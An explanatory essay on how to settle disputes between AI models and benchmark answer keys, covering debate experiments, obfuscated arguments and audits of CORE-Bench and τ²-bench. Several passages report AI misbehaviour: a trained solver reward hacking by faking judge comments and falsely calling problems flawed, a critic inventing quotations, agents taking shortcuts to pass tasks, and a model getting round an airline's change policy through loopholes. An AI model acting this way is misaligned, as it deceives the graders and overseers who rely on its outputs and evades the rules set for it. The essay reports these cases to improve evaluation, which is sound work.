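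Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied how persuasive the models were by generating several arguments for each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

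| Judges and debaters | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues let the debaters argue but not quote, and they did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This fits the results of Google DeepMind's experiment on checking Gemini's sentences. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a different story.

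Judges did better when they read the passage than when they relied on any debate about it. Model judges with the full text answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Kenton and colleagues also found, on three sets of questions with source articles, that even weak judges did best when they read the article themselves. So an adjudicator who can open the source has less need for a debate.

### When the judge has the same information

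Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on questions without a hidden article, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and judges of different strengths chose between two answers. Debate beat consultancy, but that is easy to do when the consultant is wrong half the time. Only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did significantly better after a debate than when answering alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

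The researchers then looked at the cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway, as it does in a label dispute. When the model argued alone, as a consultant, judges mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges were a little less accurate if it was right but much more accurate if it was wrong.

These effects roughly canceled out for the best judge on the questions without an article, where the model had chosen the right answer 84% of the time. The model is right much less often in disputes with a good answer key. In the earlier example, it was right in 32% of disagreements. Catching its mistakes matters more in such disputes, so debate should have a larger advantage.

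People may gain more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard a consultant instead. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return to the average. A second group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further.

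Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A critic who must disagree will attack right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* summarizes the result as showing that this setup helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who assigns a weak model to defend the answer key may therefore gain nothing.

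*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a label dispute, because it covers only questions where two models disagree. One model was right on 30% to 40% of these questions and the other on 60% to 70%, while the judges alone were right on 11% to 26%. Having the two models work together to resolve their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Debate did better with the stronger judges.

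### Debates about contested claims

Adjudicators often start with an opinion, if only that the answer key is probably right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then judged the claim again. The models could cite relevant sources.

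Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both skeptics and people with mainstream views gained about seven points. Consultancy changed overall accuracy from 61.4% to 60.0%. It helped the skeptics somewhat but lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56%.

The published percentages also show how often people gave up right and wrong answers. The first row of the table covers only sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, because a model that disputes a label also argues against the adjudicator's starting point.

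| What the judge heard | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant who disagreed | 71 of 140 (51%) | 62 of 83 (75%) | 1.5 |
| A debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) | 3.0 |

A change of mind was therefore about twice as informative after a debate. In the earlier example, the label was wrong in 450 of 1,400 disputes. If adjudicators behaved the same way there, they would correct 336 wrong labels and overturn 482 right ones after hearing only the objecting model, making the answer key worse. After a debate, they would correct 202 and overturn 144, making it slightly better.

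Debate achieved this mainly by making people less willing to change their minds, so they also kept more than half of their wrong answers. The estimate is rough, because these judges were reconsidering their own opinions, and an adjudicator may care less about defending an answer key. But it is consistent with Kim and Khashabi's finding that models keep more of their right answers when they see both arguments side by side.

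### What training teaches the debaters

Most of these experiments used models that had never been trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined the reward by judging whether each answer was right.

Without an opponent, the model learned to persuade the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote comments that seemed to come from the judge, used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. A developer who rewarded successful objections to an answer key might see the same behavior, since claiming that a problem is flawed is easier than solving it.

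The researchers then added a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the reference answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. The solver still occasionally declared problems flawed.

In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It then attacked skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and quibbled over ambiguities in the problem's wording, which rarely did. It did both even when the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

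In a label dispute, a critic trained this way could persuade the adjudicator to keep a wrong label, so a developer who adds an opponent still has to verify the opponent's claims.

### When the debate is right and the key is wrong

Judges in these experiments were scored against answer keys, which can be wrong. Suppose two models debate the SVAMP question about cookies, where the key was 2 but the right answer was 14. A judge who chooses 14 is right but would be marked wrong.

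If a judge picks the truly correct answer with probability *a*, and the key is wrong on a share *e* of two-answer questions, the measured accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a judge who is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The errors shrink the measured difference between a good procedure and a worse one, in this case from 10 points to 9. If debate is especially good at exposing these errors, it loses more points than consultancy does.

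Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had chosen the answer marked wrong. They found that the question had a false assumption or a plainly wrong answer key in three of the 24 debates and one of the 25 consultancies. Counting all four as correct judgments would raise judge accuracy from 84% to 86% in debate and from 74% to 75% in consultancy, so bad questions don't explain debate's advantage. Four cases are too few to show whether debate exposes bad questions more often.

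The debaters doubted more of the keys. After each debate, they rated how correct the marked answer was, and they judged 10% of the answers arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. Some of them had just argued against those answers, which may have made them harsher. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even a judge with full access to the story would match the key only about 92.5% of the time.

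These doubts arose even though Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every annotator with unlimited time agreed with the answer key. Khan and colleagues also required those annotators to rate the answer as unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues started from claims that experts had checked against journal articles, then used GPT-4o and manual review to choose 121 of them. These filters make the scores more trustworthy, but they also remove many questions whose labels people would dispute. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how debate works on ambiguous questions.

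The available evidence on ambiguous questions is discouraging. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the "incorrect" answer had successfully argued for a reading that supported it. Some of these six may be label variation rather than mistakes by the judge. They also read 12 misjudged debates on artificial logic puzzles, whose answers follow from stated rules. They attributed 11 of those errors to the judge's logic, one to poor debating and none to the question.

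The way experimenters choose the two answers can also hide an error in the answer key. For multiple-choice questions, Kenton and colleagues paired the key's answer with another option chosen at random. If the key is wrong on a question with four options, the right answer appears in the debate only one time in three. Otherwise, both debaters defend wrong answers, and the judge can't choose the right one.

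Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge who thought the writer had made a mistake had a reason to choose the writer's answer anyway. An adjudicator in a label dispute must instead decide whether the writer was right. The prompt in the 2026 training experiment also told the solver that all questions were solvable. If a problem had been flawed, pointing this out could not have counted as a correct answer.

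### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob can always say which half of the range has the wrong count. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when a debater can't locate the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found remedies for several tricks. For example, cross-examination can prevent a debater from using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning only after hearing the opponent's reply. They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

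Suppose a model disputes the answer to a counting problem. It divides the objects into 100 groups, gives a count for each and adds them up. Neither debater can count a whole group, so the model uses a shortcut that is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 counts are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The total is probably wrong, but the opponent can't tell which count is wrong. If the judge has time to check only one group and the opponent picks it at random, that count will almost certainly be right, and the objection will look unfounded.

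The judge can't solve this by siding with the opponent whenever an argument is long, because that would mean rejecting sound arguments too. In 37 of every 100 arguments like this one, all the counts are right, and the judge can't tell these from the rest. But if the judge accepted every long argument, a dishonest model could win by making its arguments too long to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

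In the counting example, the estimator would give each count a 99% probability of being right. The prover can't identify the wrong counts either, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is off. Together they give the total a 37% probability of being right, so the judge has no reason to accept it. The proof assumes the prover has limited computing power. The estimator's probabilities don't have to be the true ones, as long as the prover can't tell the difference.

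An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a second assumption, that a *stable* argument exists. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change its conclusion. The counting argument isn't stable, because one wrong count changes the total. Even if all 100 counts were right, the estimator would give the total only a 37% chance of being correct, and the honest prover would lose. If the question were only whether there are more than 10,000 objects, and the counts added up to 12,000, a few small errors wouldn't matter.

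Stability may be hard to achieve in disputes over exact answers, such as answers to FrontierMath problems. A prover with the right number might therefore lose unless it found a shorter argument or one the judge could check by computer.

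## How can a disputed answer be settled fairly?

Adjudicators are most likely to overturn a correct verdict when they review only the model's failures, read its argument first or have to pick a winner. The people who maintain a benchmark or training set can guard against this by following ten steps in order:

1. Write the rules for changing a label before looking at any scores.
2. Select agreements for review as well as disagreements.
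3. Hide which answer is the model's.
4. Have adjudicators solve the item before they read any rationale.
5. Present the best case for both answers.
6. Prefer checks to arguments.
7. Allow "ambiguous" and "undecided" as decisions.
8. Record the reason for every decision.
9. Re-score every model.
10. Publish the old and new versions.

There is evidence for most of these steps individually, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

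### Setting the rules and choosing the items

Maintainers who decide what counts as an error after seeing the scores may settle on a rule that favors one model without realizing it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to avoid this when a language model disagrees with labels that people assigned from a codebook (a set of written labelling rules). For each common kind of disagreement, a reviewer reads five to ten documents and assigns each one to a cause:

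- **Model error:** the written rules clearly support the reference label.
- **Reference-label fault:** the rules clearly support the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels.
- **Defect in the instructions:** the rules are unclear, but rewording them would settle the case.
- **Missing rule:** only a new criterion would settle the case.

Tai and Li reword a rule only if the same defect recurs in most of the documents reviewed. They choose all the revisions before testing any of them on a separate set of documents. They tried this on two published codebooks, one for news reports of political violence in Pakistan and one for statements about European summits. For both, the revisions reduced the targeted errors on the separate documents.

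Written rules may leave out conventions that the original annotators shared. After several rounds of training, the summit codebook's original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Independent coders working from the published text reached only about 0.43. A label that looks wrong to an outsider may follow such a convention, so maintainers should ask the original annotators if they can.

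Fixed rules can't cover every fault. If reviewers have to add a rule midway, they should also apply it to the items they have already decided.

Checking a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree, to find mistakes they share, can add a lot of work. In the earlier 1,000-question example, it adds about 360 items to check.

A model can help by searching for mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) started with summaries that other annotators had compared with their source texts. A language model proposed as many further errors as it could find, and the researchers accepted or rejected each one. The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that the original annotators had judged consistent with their sources, 128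 contained errors.

Two annotators reviewed 150 of the examples and agreed 88% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. This suggests they judged the model's proposals by similar standards, but it doesn't suggest they would have found the same errors without the model.

### Deciding a single item

An adjudicator who knows which answer is the model's may favor or reject it for that reason alone. Hiding the source is easy when both answers are a number or a label, but much harder when the adjudicator has to read an agent's long record of commands. The experts who reviewed the Clinton item saw neither the models' label nor the original one, but their study didn't measure how much difference hiding the labels made.

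Adjudicators who solve the item before reading the model's rationale have their own answer to compare with it. OpenAI's engineers formed their own opinions first when they reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, and Google DeepMind's experiment with raters also supports delaying the model's verdict. Solving the item is probably the slowest step, because a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days.

Requiring a second adjudicator, working separately, to agree to each change better protects correct labels. Suppose each adjudicator accepts 90% of right objections and 20% of wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,400 disputes, where 450 labels were wrong and 950 were right, one adjudicator would correct 405 labels and wrongly change 190. If two adjudicators had to agree and their errors were independent, they would correct about 365 and wrongly change 38.

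Once the adjudicators have their own answers, they should read the best case for each side, because judges in the debate experiments abandoned fewer right answers when they heard both sides. A model can easily write a defense of the answer key, but the adjudicators have to check the claims in that defense too.

A check can settle a dispute when neither side's argument can. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The task's code gave the same answer in all three of the maintainers' runs. The maintainers grew suspicious when the grader failed several agents that had made no visible mistake, and two more runs showed that the answer varied. Such checks take computing time and sometimes new code, but other people can repeat them.

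### When neither answer should win

Some disputes have no single right answer, and the adjudicator needs a way to say that. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends letting a judge model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. But Xu (2026) found in *Cherry-pick Override* that judge models often pick a side even when they have such an option. Xu used AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose verdicts include "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence".

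Xu tested judges on 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, picked a side on 18.7% of them. Four other models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the judges not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, so a rule that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would have missed this case.

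Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence materially supported both sides. Two judges' results met validity conditions set in advance. Those two said yes for about two-thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side, but for fewer than 12% of the claims on which they had rightly picked a side.

Maintainers can therefore enforce an "undecided" verdict by asking this question separately and withholding any verdict for one side if the answer is yes. This creates more work for people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 disputes have no single answer and that the judge picks a side in 30 of them. The question would catch about 20 of those 30, but it could also hold up as many as 108 of the other 900 decisions, even if all of those decisions were correct.

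Xu's error rates depend on AVeriTeC's own labels. Xu tried to recheck those labels but did not finish, so some of the one-sided verdicts may be defensible.

Human reviewers also need the option to say they can't tell. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 of 1,586 examples, or 11%, because the annotators couldn't tell whether the errors the model suggested were real. This made the remaining labels more reliable but removed many of the hardest cases.

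### Recording, re-scoring and publishing

Tai and Li record the old and new wording for every change to a codebook, along with the reason, the error the change targets and the expected effect. A record of label disputes should also include the objections that adjudicators rejected, so outsiders can see how often the model was wrong. Writing a short reason for each item adds little work to the review.

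Re-scoring every model can remove an apparent lead. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a new grading prompt that rejected fewer correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of online research. Anthropic also applied the prompt to GPT-5's stored answers, and GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, the same as Opus 4.5's best result. If Anthropic had kept GPT-5's old score, Opus 4.5 would have appeared to lead by almost three points.

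Re-scoring takes more work when the maintainers have changed the questions, because they have to run the models again. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1 and reported how the changes affected several combinations of agent and model.

Publishing both the original and the cleaned version of a benchmark lets readers separate a change in the benchmark from a change in the models. A Princeton group keeps the original 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, available as *τ-bench (airline, original)* and notes that 24 of them have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains only the other 26. Scores on the clean version are less precise because each task is worth almost four percentage points instead of two.

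Publishing the corrected answers also creates a risk that later models will learn them. The maintainers of a private benchmark can instead publish how many objections they accepted, rejected and left undecided.

### CORE-Bench: rightful overturns, but few checks of passes

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the maintainers' own software. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95%, as Sayash Kapoor, one of the maintainers, explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. About two-thirds of the total rise came from the change of software, and the rest came from the corrections.

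The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and set a 95% prediction interval around the results. With three runs, the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the grader accepted only that number. As an example, Anthropic reports that an answer of 96.12 failed when the key was 96.124991…

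Overturning such verdicts was right, as anyone can confirm by comparing the numbers. In other cases the question was unclear, and the maintainers reasonably accepted a second valid reading alongside the first. It would have been unreasonable to replace one reading with the other.

The researcher who found the faults and raised the objection worked for Anthropic, and so had an interest in the result. But the maintainers reviewed the answers themselves before making the final decision.

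Kapoor doesn't describe a systematic review of the passes, but the published figures suggest that at least one was false. A score of 78% on 45 tasks means 35 passes and 10 failures. The maintainers changed eight failures to passes, which left the two failures that Kapoor reports. They also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. If these counts are correct, the removed task must have been a pass, even though the agent couldn't have completed it as intended. That would leave 42 passes out of 44, which matches the final score of 95.5%.

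Nadgir and colleagues later audited both passes and failures. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both. One shortcut let an agent find the answer by counting rows in a data file, without reproducing the paper's results. The table shows how the audit handled each combination of verdict and work.

| Original verdict | What the agent's record showed | Action |
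|---|---|---|
| Pass | Correct reproduction and computation | None |
| Pass | Correct computation after running only the necessary code | None |
| Pass | An answer guessed or taken from an existing file | Remove the task |
| Fail | Correct reproduction and computation | Edit the task or grader |
| Fail | A mistake by the agent | None |
| Fail | A task that nobody could complete | Remove the task |

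Even this audit examined failures more closely than passes. A language model screened all the records, and people then read every failure but only the passes that the model had flagged.

The researchers removed or edited the 31 faulty tasks, added ten new ones and tested 20 combinations of model and software on the resulting 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7%, and the best combination, which used Opus 4.6, scored 100%. The new tasks make it hard to say how many of Opus 4.5's earlier passes were false, but Kapoor's conclusion that leading agents had nearly solved the benchmark held up.

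The original leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows both the automatic and the manually corrected score for Opus 4.5, but only the automatic score for every other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 62% with Claude Code. The fair comparison is with Opus 4.5's automatic score of 78%, not its corrected score of 95%.

### τ²-bench: a route around the airline's rules

In τ²-bench, Sierra's successor to τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers while following a company's written policy. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader treated refusal as the correct response. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule: cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then change the flight.

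Anthropic's system card calls this behavior a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Its guide to agent evaluations says the model "failed" the test as written but found a better solution for the customer. Neither a better result for the customer nor the model's sympathy for a customer whose relative had died settles the dispute, because the task was to help the customer within the airline's rules.

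The policy's wording allowed the upgrade route, so it was wrong to treat refusal as the only acceptable answer. But it would also have been wrong to accept only the upgrade, because the policy's apparent purpose was to prevent such changes. In Tai and Li's terms, the instructions were defective if Sierra had meant to block every route, and a rule was missing if Sierra had never considered the question, but only Sierra could say which was the case.

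The fair remedy was to mark the item as ambiguous, clarify the policy and run every model again. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out any way to make a change.

Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults in the airline tasks itself and sent the corrections to Sierra. On the corrected version, the newer Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic reported corrected scores only for its own models, though it advised against using the airline section to compare models.

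Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* later included several of Anthropic's fixes and others from an Amazon audit. Sierra therefore made the final decision about the benchmark, but only after Anthropic had published scores based on its own version.

Anthropic's system card does not describe a review of passes on the airline tasks. Such a review can matter because, as Kapoor notes, τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the grader compares the final state of the environment with a target. An agent that does nothing could match the target whenever the right decision is to refuse a change.

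Wrong keys could also reward agents for breaking the rules. Some of the faulty tasks the Princeton group excluded had keys that required cancelling flights against policy. *SABER* (2025) also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks.

### When models know more than the available experts

CORE-Bench's maintainers could rerun the code, and Sierra could explain what its policy meant. A disputed answer to a research-level mathematics problem is harder to settle if the model is better at the problem than anyone available to check it. Independent models, formal proof and outside reviewers can each do part of the adjudicator's work.

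An independent model can solve the problem again without seeing either answer. Its agreement with the first model is stronger evidence the less often it repeats that model's mistakes. In the earlier example of yes/no questions, the first model is right in 32% of disputes. If a second model that is also 90% accurate gives the same answer, the probability that the label is wrong rises to 81% when the two models' errors are independent, but only to 47% when the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes.

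Maintainers should choose a second model from another developer and measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on questions with well-checked answers. Even then, if the models agree on a disputed answer, maintainers should look for a decisive check before changing the answer key.

With a machine-checked proof, the expert only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. To reduce the risk of a mismatch, two people could write the statement separately before seeing either answer. A proof could then show that the two versions are equivalent. This can take a lot of work, and it can't settle what an ambiguous question was meant to ask.

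Outside reviewers can check whether the maintainers followed their own rules, even if they can't solve the problem. They can read the record of decisions, recheck a random sample of the simpler ones and confirm that every model was scored against the same key. Reviewers from outside the benchmark team may still have an interest in the result. Amazon and Anthropic, which develop models, contributed fixes to Sierra's benchmark, and Z.AI, another developer, contributed to 11 of the 28 changes in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Developers often have the best tools for finding faults, so maintainers should consider their objections but leave the decisions to people who don't gain from a higher score.
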